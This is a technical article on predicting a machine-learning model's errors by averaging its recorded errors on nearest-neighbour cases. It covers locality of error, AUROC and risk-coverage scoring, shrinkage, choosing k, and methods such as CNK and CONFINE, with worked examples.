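# Predicting a model's errors from its errors on similar cases

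## The problem and the terms it needs

A machine-learning model that does well on average can still fail often on particular kinds of input. One way to predict such failures uses an error record, a set of cases in which someone has already compared the model's prediction with the right answer. For each new case, called the query case, one finds the most similar cases in the record, called its neighbours. The model's average error on the neighbours is the local error estimate, which serves as a forecast of its error on the query case.

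Versions of the idea are older than today's neural networks. Chemists who predict a compound's activity from its structure have long had to state an applicability domain, the range of compounds for which they consider a model's predictions reliable. Researchers with several classifiers (models that sort inputs into classes) had the related problem of choosing which one should handle a given case. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites the "delegating classifiers" of 2004, in which one classifier hands its difficult cases to a more specialised one.

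### What an average hides

Suppose a model judges whether photographs from a car's camera show a pedestrian. Its developers test it on 1,000 photographs, 816 taken by day and 184 at night, and it answers 900 correctly. It gets 808 of the daytime photographs right (99%) but only 92 of the night ones (50%), which is no better than random guessing.

The score of 90% is correct, but it doesn't describe the model's accuracy on either kind of photograph. It is a weighted average, 0.816 × 0.99 + 0.184 × 0.50, and the weights depend on the mix of pictures the developers happened to collect. A different model that was wrong on one photograph in ten, day and night, would get the same score. In a northern winter, with half the driving in the dark, the original model would be right only about 75% of the time, even though it hadn't changed. The score also doesn't show that 92 of the 100 errors are in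 less than a fifth of the photographs.

Errors are easier to predict when they are concentrated in similar cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two imaginary driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often fails at night. The other does better overall but fails at random. They judge the first system safer because a human can take over at dusk.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example, a model that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87. AUROC is a ranking score, explained below, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.94 on pneumothorax cases with a chest drain in the picture and 0.77 on those without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment for the condition, and 80% of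 the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. So the overall score came mostly from patients who had already been treated, and the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk.

Nobody had labelled the chest drains beforehand. A radiologist noticed the pattern while looking through the model's misses and then labelled the test images by hand. A chest drain is harder to think of in advance than day or night. According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), standard practice is to break results down by recorded attributes such as a patient's age and sex. That breakdown would have missed the drains. A forecast from neighbouring cases needs a measure of nearness that puts the weak group's members together, but it doesn't need a name for the group.

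### Error, distance and neighbours

The model's error on a case is a number we can compute once we know the right answer. For a classifier, it is usually 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a model that predicts a quantity, it might be the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The average error over the whole record is the base error rate, which is 0.10 in the pedestrian example.

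The expected error at a point is the average error that the model would make over many cases with exactly the same input. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, write it, for a model $f$ and an input $x$, as

$$R(f,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell(Y, f(x)) \mid X = x\,\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the measure of error and $Y$ is the right answer, which can vary even while the input stays the same. With errors of 0 and 1 this is simply the probability of a wrong prediction given the input, the form that *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) uses. Nobody gets to observe it. The same photograph hardly ever turns up twice, so each stored point offers a single 0 or 1, and the query case offers nothing yet. Averaging over neighbours is a way round this: nearby inputs stand in for repetitions of the same input.

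Lahlou and colleagues split the expected error into two parts. One is the error that even the best possible predictor would make at $x$, because the answer itself varies there. The other is the excess, which belongs to the particular model. If the right answer scatters around a mean $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and error means squared difference, then

$$R(f,x) = \sigma^2(x) + (f(x) - \mu(x))^2.$$

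More data or a better model can shrink the last term. Neither does anything to $\sigma^2(x)$.

A held-out case is a labelled case that the developers kept out of training. Training pulls a model's predictions towards the answers it trains on. Lahlou and colleagues note that a large error at a point typically shrinks a great deal once that point is added to the training data. An error record made of training cases would therefore understate the model's errors on new cases.

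Finding similar cases requires a way to measure the distance between inputs, and raw photographs and sentences don't come with a useful one. The usual solution is to measure distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from the inputs. The embeddings can come from a separate network or from the model under study. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) used a separate network that gives texts of similar meaning nearby lists, and turned each multiple-choice question into 1,024 numbers. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier and took 512 numbers per picture from just before its output layer.

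Two distances are common. For embeddings $a$ and $b$,

$$d_{\text{Euclidean}}(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}, \qquad d_{\text{cosine}}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two lists, seen as arrows from the origin, and ignores their lengths. The two measures can pick out different nearest neighbours. For a query case at (3, 4) and stored cases at (6, 8) and (4, 3), the Euclidean distances are 5 and about 1.4, so (4, 3) is nearer. The cosine distances are 0 and 0.04, so (6, 8) is nearer. If the model was right on one stored case and wrong on the other, a forecast based on the nearest case will depend on which distance is used.

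The k nearest neighbours are the k stored cases closest to the query case, where the user picks k. If k is 10 and the model was wrong on six of the ten, the local error estimate is 0.6, compared with a base error rate of 0.10.

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) traces the theory of prediction from neighbours to two unpublished reports by Fix and Hodges in 1951 and 1952, followed in 1967 by Cover and Hart's proof that, with enough data, the error rate of nearest-neighbour classification is at most twice the best achievable. That result applies here if "the model was wrong" is the label to predict, but it helps less than it seems to, because the best achievable error rate from a given embedding may itself be high. A factor of two is also a lot when failures are rare. With a base error rate of 10%, for example, always forecasting "no error" is wrong in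 only one case out of ten.

### Locality of error

The method assumes locality of error, which means that the closer two cases are, the more similar the model's errors on them are. The distance between cases must therefore reflect whatever makes this model fail. This is a stronger requirement than that nearby cases look similar to a person.

The pedestrian model shows how the assumption can fail. If the embedding reflects brightness, night photographs lie close together, so a night query case gets night neighbours and an estimate near 0.5. But if the embedding comes from a network trained to disregard lighting, which is sensible in many applications, a street at midnight and the same street at noon have almost the same embedding. The night query case then gets a mixture of day and night neighbours, and its local error estimate falls towards the base error rate of 0.10. The model's errors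 are still just as concentrated in night photographs, but distance in this embedding no longer separates those photographs from daytime ones.

Locality is thus an empirical claim about a given model and distance, and it needs checking again when either changes. Early evidence on language models is mixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 492 pairings of 41 language models with error predictors that used numerical representations of the question text. Most predictors ranked failures slightly better or slightly worse than chance, and a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The predictors were logistic regressions and boosted decision trees, so the result does not directly test neighbour averages, but it suggests that general-purpose text representations may carry little information about which questions a model will get wrong.

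*The Routing Plateau* (2026) is more favourable to predicting from neighbours. It compared trained routers, which choose which of several language models should answer a query, with a plain estimate based on each model's correctness on neighbouring queries. Across five benchmarks, the trained routers scored at most 0.006 higher than the neighbour estimate at ranking correct models above incorrect ones. Both methods used the same sort of embedding. The neighbour estimate seems to capture about as much of the embedding's useful information as training does, but the comparison doesn't show how much useful information the embedding contained.

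### Three questions often confused

Researchers can ask whether a query case is unlike the data, whether the right answer is ambiguous for cases like it, or whether the model has been wrong on similar cases. Only the last question is about the model's record, but researchers often measure one of these things and draw conclusions about another.

The night photographs illustrate how the three differ. They make up 18% of the data, so they are not unusual. Even if human labellers agree on every one of them, so that the right answers are unambiguous, the model is still wrong half the time. The model may correctly classify a pedestrian in a carnival costume who resembles nothing in the record, and labellers might disagree about a shop-window dummy photographed at noon.

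*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that ambiguity is an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, contain objects from more than one class. Models are much less certain about these photographs, even though they come from the same collection as the training data. Uncertainty scores distinguished them from pictures of classes absent from training with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a classifier for cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with great confidence if the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

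Distance in an embedding is not a reliable test of unfamiliarity either. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. A common distance-based score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and their embeddings overlapped.

A classifier can also fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that most work on detecting unfamiliar inputs has the stated aim of detecting a classifier's failures, but tests its methods against an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on whether the classifier was right. This test rewards a method for accepting a familiar input that the classifier gets wrong. They propose scoring each method on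 how well it detects the failures themselves.

Every model makes errors where the right answer is ambiguous, so a high local error estimate may reflect the ambiguity, the model's weakness, or both. Someone deciding whether to refuse a prediction can ignore this difference, but it matters for deciding whether to collect more training data. When all the stored cases are far from the query case, even the k nearest are not similar to it, so their errors are weak evidence of how the model will do on it.

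### How to score an error predictor

An error predictor gives each case a number, and a higher number means it predicts more error. For example, a very crude predictor for the pedestrian model gives 0.50 to every night photograph and 0.01 to every daytime one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher number than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. The 100 failures and 900 successes make 90,000 pairs. In 74,336 of them, the failure is a night picture and the success a daytime one, so the order is right. In 736 the order is reversed, and the other 14,928 are ties. Adding half the ties to the correctly ordered pairs gives an AUROC of (74,336 + 7,464) / 90,000, or about 0.91.

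The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a system refuses more cases, starting with those that have the highest forecasts. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the error rate among them. Refusing all night photographs leaves a coverage of 81.6% and lowers the risk from 10% to about 1% (8 errors in 816). If the system must answer 90% of cases, it has to answer 84 of the night photographs, and the risk rises to about 5.6%.

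Gogulapati reports a real point on such a curve. His classifier of small photographs was wrong on 7.08% of test images. When he excluded the images on which its output probabilities were most spread out, 84.82% of the images remained, and the classifier was wrong on 2.05% of those. That measure of spread had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance in the embedding from the centre of the predicted class. These results come from one training run on one dataset.

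Researchers disagree about how to summarize the curve in one number. Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under it, because it reflects both how good the classifier is and how well the scores rank its failures. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) prefers AUROC, because a more accurate classifier gets a lower curve even if its failures are no easier to detect. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) found that the area gives too much weight to failures among the cases that look safest, because so few cases remain at very low coverage that one error raises the rate sharply. Its team includes three of the people behind the original recommendation. They divide the undetected errors by all cases instead of by those kept, which gives 8 in 1,000 in the pedestrian example.

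AUROC has its own limitation, since it does not measure the model's accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that if models were ranked only by predictability, a model that always fails would come first. This problem mostly disappears when we compare error predictors for a single model, because they are all tested on the same failures.

Calibration is a separate matter from ranking. A forecast is calibrated if, among the cases that get a forecast of 0.3, about 30% turn out to be errors. Gogulapati checks this by sorting forecasts into 15 bins and comparing the average forecast in each with the actual error rate. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast and the 0 or 1 that follows, mixes calibration with ranking; lower is better. Here are three forecasts for the 1,000 photographs, with ties broken at random:

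| Forecast | AUROC | Error among 816 photographs kept | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 by night, 0.01 by day | 0.91 | 1% | 0.054 |
| Half those values | 0.91 | 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.10 for every photograph | 0.50 | 10% | 0.090 |

Halving every forecast doesn't change the ranking or the refusals, but anyone who weighs the cost of a human check against the forecast would underestimate the risk of error by half. The constant forecast of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which photographs to refuse.

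## Computing an error estimate from neighbouring cases

The calculation behind a local error estimate has five steps:

1. Run the model on each of the $n$ cases in the error record and store its error $e_i$ on case $x_i$.
2. Compute an embedding of each stored case.
3. When a query case $x$ arrives, compute its embedding with the same network.
4. Measure the distance from the query case to the stored cases and keep the k nearest.
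5. Average the errors of those k neighbours, giving neighbour $i$ a weight $w_i$.

In symbols,

$$\hat e(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} w_i\, e_i}{\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} w_i}$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of the k neighbours. Nobody needs to know the right answer for the query case, retrain the model or look inside it.

### Weights

Equal weights give the plain average of the neighbours' errors. The alternative is to weight each neighbour by the reciprocal of its distance, $w_i = 1/d(x, x_i)$. *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters* (2025) treats these as the two standard choices and notes that reciprocal weights can improve accuracy if the averaged quantity varies smoothly with distance.

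The choice of weights can matter a good deal. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) picks a solver for a computational problem by averaging each solver's recorded running time on the problems with the nearest embeddings. On one collection of logic problems, the running-time score was 33% worse with equal weights than with reciprocal weights.

Reciprocal weights can make the estimate depend almost entirely on one neighbour, which matters more when each error is either 0 or 1. Suppose one neighbour is nearly a duplicate of the query case, at distance 0.01, and nine others are at distance 0.5. The near-duplicate gets a weight of 100 and the others get 2 each, so the near-duplicate has 85% of the total weight. If the model was wrong on three of the ten, the estimate is 0.05 when it was right on the near-duplicate and 0.88 when it was wrong on it. The effective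 number of neighbours, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is only 1.4.

A kernel that levels off at short distances avoids this. With the Gaussian weight $w_i = \exp(-d^2/2)$, the same two estimates are 0.30 and 0.31.

### Absolute and signed errors

For a model that predicts a quantity, the stored error can be absolute, $|y_i - f(x_i)|$, or signed, $y_i - f(x_i)$. Averaging absolute errors gives the likely size of the error on the query case. Averaging signed errors gives its likely direction, and that average can be added to the prediction as a correction.

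Suppose a model forecasts temperature, and in four neighbouring cases the true value exceeded the forecast by 2, 3, 1 and 2 degrees. The average absolute error and the average signed error (true value minus forecast) are both 2, so adding 2 degrees to the new forecast is sensible. If the signed errors had been 2, −3, 1 and −2, the average absolute error would still be 2, but the average signed error would be −0.5, and correcting by that amount would probably make the forecast worse. A correction reduces the expected squared error by the square of the systematic error, but increases it by the variance of the estimated correction. In this second example, the estimated variance is about 1.4, while the estimated systematic error squared is 0.25.

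Weather forecasters have used signed errors in this way for years. They call a past forecast that resembles the current one an analogue. *Kalman filter and analog schemes to postprocess numerical weather predictions* (Delle Monache, Nipen and colleagues, 2011) took a standard bias-correction procedure that normally runs through forecasts in chronological order and ran it through the analogues instead. The procedure was tested on wind speeds. The observations came from 400 surface stations, according to *Analog Kalman Filter (AnKF)*, a web page by the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR. *Improvement of Medium-Range Forecasts Using the Analog-Dynamical Method* (Yu, Huang and Chou) used the errors of historical analogues to correct ten-day forecasts.

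*Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions* (Bosnić and Kononenko, 2010) describes a related signed estimate called CNK, which is the average right answer among the query case's neighbours minus the model's prediction for the query case. It uses no past predictions. CNK differs from the neighbours' average signed error by the gap between the model's average prediction for the neighbours and its prediction for the query case. If the model has correctly learned a steep trend and the neighbours all lie on one side of the query case, the trend makes CNK large even though the neighbours' recorded errors are small.

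An error recorded only as right or wrong has no sign. With two classes, a local error rate above one half is still a reason to reverse the prediction. With more than two, a high error rate is a reason to distrust the answer but doesn't indicate which other answer is right.

### A worked example

The pedestrian model has a base error rate of 0.10 on a record of 1,000 photographs. A new photograph arrives, taken at dusk, and the model was wrong on three of its 10 nearest neighbours. With equal weights the raw estimate is 0.30. Its standard error is

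$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{10}} \approx 0.14,$$

so the estimate is less than one and a half standard errors above the base error rate. Even if the model's errors were scattered at random, about 7% of query cases would have three or more wrong neighbours out of ten. In a batch of 1,000 photographs that would be 70 false alarms.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the raw estimate towards the base error rate $p_0$ as if the record held $m$ extra neighbours with exactly that rate:

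$$\tilde e(x) = \frac{k\,\hat e(x) + m\,p_0}{k + m}.$$

With a prior worth 10 cases, the three real errors are joined by one imaginary error, and the estimate falls to 4/20, or 0.20.

The best $m$ depends on how much the true local error rate varies across cases. If its variance is $\tau^2$, the linear mixture with the smallest expected squared error has $m = p_0(1-p_0)/\tau^2 - 1$. In the pedestrian example, the rate is 0.50 at night and 0.01 by day, so $m$ is about 1.5 and the estimate for three wrong neighbours out of ten is 0.27. If the local rates had a standard deviation of only 0.03, $m$ would be 99 and the estimate would be 0.12. The raw local estimates also vary by chance, so their variance overstates $\tau^2$. A developer has to subtract the variance due to chance or choose $m$ by testing several values on held-out cases.

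When every query case has the same k and equal weights, shrinkage improves the forecasts as probabilities but leaves the ranking of cases unchanged.

Suppose now that k is 50. If the model was wrong on 15 of the 50, the raw estimate is still 0.30, but its standard error is 0.065 and shrinkage with $m = 10$ only lowers it to 0.27. If errors were scattered at random, fewer than one query case in 10,000 would have 15 or more neighbours that the model got wrong. But the extra 40 photographs are further from the query case, and many may be ordinary daytime pictures. If the model was wrong on nine of the 50, the raw estimate is 0.18 with a standard error of 0.054. That standard error measures only the noise in the average, so it does not show that the average now includes photographs unlike the query case.

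Estimating the local error rate takes far more neighbours when errors are rare. The table gives the number of neighbours at which the standard error is a quarter of the true local error rate, and the chance that ten neighbours include no errors.

| True local error rate | Neighbours needed | Chance of no errors among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 37 | 3% |
| 0.10 | 144 | 35% |
| 0.01 | about 1,600 | 90% |
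| 0.001 | about 16,000 | 99% |

If the local error rate is 1%, the required neighbourhood is larger than the whole record of photographs. Finding no errors among the neighbours is also weak evidence of safety. If the model was right on all 10 neighbours, the local error rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50 correct neighbours, the limit is about 6%.

### Choosing k

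The expected squared difference between the raw estimate and the true local error rate $p$ is the sum of the estimate's variance and its squared bias. The variance is roughly $p(1-p)/k$, so it falls as $k$ grows. The bias is the gap between $p$ and the average true rate over the neighbourhood, and it usually grows as the neighbourhood expands to include more distant cases.

A small k gives a lower expected squared difference than a large one only when the large k adds quite a lot of bias. Suppose the true rate is 0.30 for the dusk photograph and its 10 nearest neighbours, but averages 0.18 over the nearest 50. With k = 10, the expected squared difference is 0.021, all of it variance. With k = 50, it is about 0.017, of which 0.014 is squared bias. The larger neighbourhood is slightly better by this measure, even though it underestimates the risk by 0.12 on average. A developer who mainly wants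 to find the dangerous cases might still prefer the smaller one.

How quickly the bias grows depends on the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which cases vary. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) summarize the classical analysis in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*: the distance to the k-th neighbour scales as $(k/n)^{1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. With 10 neighbours out of 1,000 photographs, $k/n = 0.01$. If the photographs fill a space about one unit wide, that distance is of the order of 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.79 in 20. In 20 dimensions the nearest 1% of the cases are therefore spread over most of the space, so choosing a small k doesn't ensure close neighbours. Raising k to 50 only increases the distance to 0.86.

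More data helps slowly in a space with many dimensions. *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (2026) gives a bound on the mean squared error of order $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $d$ is the number of dimensions, for $d \geq 2$. Halving the bound takes four times as many cases in two dimensions and 2,048 times as many in 20.

The bound requires the estimated quantity, here the expected error, to be smooth in the sense that it can differ between two cases only by an amount that depends on the share of the data lying closer to one case than the other case does. The paper states that Euclidean geometry alone doesn't guarantee this smoothness, so requiring it is another form of the locality assumption.

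The relevant dimension can be much lower than the length of the embedding. Photographs from a car might each be represented by 512 numbers but vary mainly in lighting, weather, road type and a few other respects. Banerjee and Sarkar credit Kpotufe (2011) with observing that the distance to the neighbours shrinks at the rate set by this intrinsic dimension, even if nobody estimates the dimension.

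A single value of k may not suit the whole record. Banerjee and Sarkar illustrate this with 1,000 noisy points from a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end and slowly at the other. They fitted a small neural network to the k points nearest each query. With five points, the fit followed the rapid oscillations but was rough elsewhere. With 20, it missed the rapid oscillations but was smooth over the rest of the curve.

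Their solution adapts a rule that Lepskii published in 1990. It repeatedly doubles the size of the neighbourhood and keeps the largest one whose estimate is statistically indistinguishable from those of all the smaller ones. Their theory assumes normally distributed noise of known size. The rule could be applied to right-or-wrong errors, but it would be slow to detect changes in the error rate as the neighbourhood grows. For example, error rates of 12 in 40 and 19 in 160 still count as consistent if each may be off by two standard errors, although the estimate has dropped from 0.30 to 0.12.

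### A bound on the error at the query case

The analysis so far concerns how well an average estimates an error rate. Banerjee and Sarkar also prove an inequality that links the model's error on the neighbours directly to its error on the query case. Let $f_0$ be the noise-free truth and $g = f - f_0$ the model's error against it. Number the neighbours $x_1$ to $x_k$, and let $R$ be the distance from the query case to the furthest of them. Then

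$$g(x)^2 \;\le\; 2 \cdot \frac{g(x_1)^2 + \dots + g(x_k)^2}{k} \;+\; 2L^2 R^{2\alpha}.$$

The squared error at the query case is at most twice the neighbours' mean squared error plus a smoothness term. The constant $L$ limits how fast the model and the truth together can change with distance, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, describes how smooth they are.

The original result is for a network trained only on the k neighbours, but the argument works for any sufficiently smooth model. The error $g$ can change by at most $LR^{\alpha}$ between a neighbour and the query case, so its size at the query case is at most its size at the neighbour plus $LR^{\alpha}$. Squaring both sides, using $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$, and averaging over the neighbours gives the inequality.

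Suppose the neighbours' mean squared error is 4, $L$ is 2 and $\alpha$ is 1. The bound is then 8.08 at a distance of 0.1, as in the two-dimensional example, and about 13 at a distance of 0.79, as in the 20-dimensional one.

The inequality is difficult to use in practice. It requires the neighbours' error measured against $f_0$, but the record contains only observed answers, whose noise adds its variance to the mean squared error on held-out cases. An observed value of 13 could come from a model error of 4 and a noise variance of 9, or from a model error of 13 and no noise. Substituting the observed value still gives an upper bound on average, but the bound can be very loose. The smoothness constant $L$ is also usually unknown.

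The inequality also doesn't apply to right-or-wrong outcomes. A classifier's answer jumps from one class to another at its decision boundary, so no finite $L$ limits how fast it changes. The classifier can therefore be right about one photograph and wrong about another that is almost identical.

Replacing the outcome with the probability of error doesn't fully solve this. Suppose that 80% of photographs near some point on the boundary show a pedestrian. The model is wrong 20% of the time on the side where it answers "pedestrian" and 80% of the time on the side where it answers "no pedestrian". The error probability therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 across the boundary, and a neighbourhood that includes both sides averages the two. The jump disappears only where the boundary is in the right place, so that both answers are equally likely to be correct. A developer can avoid the problem by using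 only neighbours that received the same answer as the query case, but must then look further away to find them.

### Local estimates without the model's recorded errors

Several older methods also look at the region around a query case but don't average the model's own past errors. Bosnić and Kononenko compared nine estimates on 28 datasets with eight types of regression model, which makes 224 combinations. Besides CNK, the nine included:

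- local cross-validation, which trains new models on the neighbours, leaving out one neighbour at a time, and averages the errors on the neighbours left out;
- local sensitivity, which adds an extra example to the training data, retrains the model and measures how far the prediction moves;
- bagging variance, the disagreement among 50 models trained on random resamples of the data;
- density, which treats a case as less reliable the fewer training cases lie around it.

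A combination counted as a success if the estimate had a statistically significant positive correlation with the prediction error. A mixture of bagging variance and the absolute version of CNK had the highest average success rate, at 54%. Bagging variance alone came next, followed by absolute CNK and local cross-validation.

No method was best everywhere. The signed version of CNK succeeded on 86% of datasets when the model was a regression tree, and local cross-validation succeeded on 61% when it was a support vector machine or a random forest. Success rates varied even more between datasets. On data about computer processors, 81% of the combinations of estimate and model succeeded, but on a dataset of 20 brain measurements only 1% did. Size can't be the whole explanation, because only 3% succeeded on a dataset of 125 fruit flies.

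Bosnić and Kononenko therefore chose an estimate separately for each dataset and model. They tried all nine on part of the available cases and kept the one with the highest average correlation. The chosen estimate's correlation was significant in 73% of combinations. This figure is not quite comparable with the 54%, because the procedure was too slow to run on more than 15 of the 28 datasets, although they chose those 15 to range from easy to hard. A significant correlation can still be weak, so these percentages don't show how useful the forecasts would be.

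### CONFINE

In *No Longer Confidential* (2012), Briesemeister, Rahnenführer and Kohlbacher objected that existing estimators ignored the errors the model had made. Their method, CONFINE, is the local error estimate with equal weights. It finds the nearest training cases by Euclidean distance, averages the model's squared errors on them, and subtracts the result from 1 so that a higher score means more confidence. They adapted it from Dimitrov and colleagues' earlier method for classifiers. The errors can come from the training data or from cross-validation, which tests the model on parts of the data left out of training.

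They choose k from the training data. In each of five rounds they split the data in half, use each half in turn to test the values of k, and record the value that predicts errors best. The final k is the average of the recorded values. They use halves, rather than the more usual fifths or tenths, to have many test cases for each choice.

A companion method, CONFIVE, estimates error from the variance of the right answers among the neighbours, without using the model's predictions. The idea is that a model will predict poorly where similar cases have very different answers. This is doubtful where the answers follow a steep but regular trend, since a model can fit such a trend well.

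#### From score to interval

A score of this kind is hard to interpret, so Briesemeister and colleagues convert it into an interval meant to contain the right answer 80% of the time. They sort the training cases by score, find where the query case falls in that order, and collect the signed errors of the 50 cases on either side. The interval runs from the prediction plus the 10% quantile of those errors to the prediction plus the 90% quantile.

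They also tried the more obvious approach of taking the quantiles from the neighbours' errors alone, but it did worse. They suggest that the neighbours supplied too few errors, which is plausible because the 10% and 90% quantiles of ten errors depend almost entirely on the most extreme values. The pooled version uses the neighbours only to judge how risky the query case is, then estimates the likely size of the error from about 100 cases with similar scores, whether or not they are near the query case.

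The same approach would work for right-or-wrong errors. If the model was wrong on 20% of the recorded cases with a raw estimate near 0.30, 0.20 is the better forecast. This adjustment serves the same purpose as shrinkage but doesn't require choosing $m$.

#### The test

They measured success with what they call the confidence–error correlation. This is the correlation between the interval widths and the absolute errors, divided by the highest correlation the same widths and errors could reach if paired in the best order. A value of 1 would mean that wider intervals always went with larger errors. Even an excellent method will score well below 1, because a prediction with a high risk of error can still turn out to be accurate.

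They first used artificial data from a known formula, so they could vary the number of cases, the number of irrelevant features and the noise. CONFINE averaged 0.05 on datasets of 100 cases and 0.22 on larger ones. It averaged 0.19 when the model used at most ten features and 0.05 when it used more, as expected if extra dimensions make the neighbours less similar. Under the best conditions (1,000 cases, at most ten features and little noise), it reached 0.30. Under those conditions, the fifth of predictions with the narrowest intervals had a mean squared error 48% below the average.

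The real data came from two biological problems. The first was to predict how strongly short protein fragments bind to MHC molecules, which display such fragments to the immune system. It had 12 datasets of 1,157 to 3,089 fragments each. The second, known as QSAR, was to predict the activity of chemical compounds from their structure. It had eight datasets of 66 to 397 compounds each, with up to 1,872 features.

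The competing methods included local cross-validation, local sensitivity and bagging, along with two simple measures from work on applicability domains: the number of training cases near the query case, and its average distance from the training data. Another was the absolute difference between the prediction and the neighbours' average answer, which is the same as absolute CNK. The table shows the average confidence–error correlations for linear regression and for a non-linear model, support vector regression (SVR). Local cross-validation and local sensitivity were too slow to run with SVR.

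| Estimator | MHC, linear | QSAR, linear | MHC, SVR | QSAR, SVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFINE | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| CONFIVE | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Absolute CNK | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Bagging | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Local cross-validation | 0.16 | 0.08 | – | – |
| Local sensitivity | 0.10 | −0.08 | – | – |
| Average distance | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Number of neighbours | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

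With linear regression on the MHC data, CONFINE did about twice as well as bagging and the two simple measures. On the small QSAR datasets, bagging was clearly better. CONFINE improved to 0.13 on those with more than 100 training compounds. With SVR, CONFINE had the highest correlation on the QSAR data, but this part of the study used one round of cross-validation instead of five.

The results only partly support the idea that recorded errors are what matters. On the MHC data, absolute CNK did almost as well as CONFINE with the linear model and slightly better with SVR, although it uses no recorded errors. A linear model can't fit a curved relationship, and comparing its predictions with the answers for nearby cases may reveal the misfit as well as recorded errors do.

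With SVR, even the number of neighbours nearly matched CONFINE's correlation, but it was much worse at finding the safest predictions. Keeping only the fifth of predictions with the narrowest intervals reduced the mean squared error by 18% with the number of neighbours, 41% with CONFINE and 50% with bagging.

CONFINE was also faster than bagging. With SVR on the QSAR data, it took 9 milliseconds per prediction, while bagging took about three seconds. Averaged over the estimators, the 80% intervals contained the right answer for 74% of the MHC cases but only 54% of the QSAR cases.

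Briesemeister and colleagues also asked whether a developer could tell in advance how good the error forecasts would be. On the MHC data, the confidence–error correlation on the training data was strongly correlated (0.91) with the one on the test data, but on the QSAR data the two were unrelated. The researchers left signed error estimates, and the corrections these would allow, to future work.

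### Similarity weights in materials science

Korolev, Nevolin and Protsenko (2022), in *A universal similarity based approach for predictive uncertainty quantification in materials science*, tested a weighted version on models that predict band gaps, which govern how materials conduct electricity. They averaged the absolute errors on training structures, weighting each error by the fourth power of that structure's similarity to the query structure. A structure with a similarity of 0.5 therefore counts about a tenth as much as one with a similarity of 0.9.

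The tests covered four combinations of model and material, with between 358 and 14,204 structures each, and compared the estimate with a different method in each. The estimate ranked errors better than the variance from a Gaussian process, the disagreement among models trained on random halves of the data, and a variance estimate for random forests. It did worse than an ensemble of ten neural networks, which takes ten times as much computation to train as a single network.

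For metal–organic frameworks, which are porous materials, a simple model matched the average error of the best published neural network when restricted to the 13% of structures with the lowest forecast errors.

The comparison favours recorded errors in one respect, because they include noise in the answers as well as the model's own mistakes, while the other methods estimate only uncertainty about the model. Korolev and colleagues consider the comparison fair because their band gaps came from computer calculations with little noise, but they caution that this probably wouldn't hold for laboratory measurements.

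## Which past errors to store

CONFINE can average errors from the model's own training data. This is tolerable for a linear regression with a few features and thousands of cases, because such a model can't fit every case separately, but a large neural network often can. Suppose the pedestrian model had got every training photograph right, including the night ones. All the neighbours of any query case would then have an error of 0, so the local error estimate would be 0 for every query case. With all the forecasts tied, the AUROC would be 0.5, even though the model still fails on half of new night photographs.

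For linear least-squares regression there is an exact formula. Let $r_i$ be the model's error on training case $i$, and let $h_i$, the leverage, measure how strongly that case's own answer pulls the prediction for it. If the case had been left out of training, the error on it would have been

$$r_i^{\text{out}} = \frac{r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

At a leverage of 0.1 the training error is 10% too small, and at 0.9 it is too small by a factor of ten. A model with enough parameters to fit every answer exactly has $h_i = 1$ and $r_i = 0$, so the formula becomes 0/0 and the training errors contain no information about new cases.

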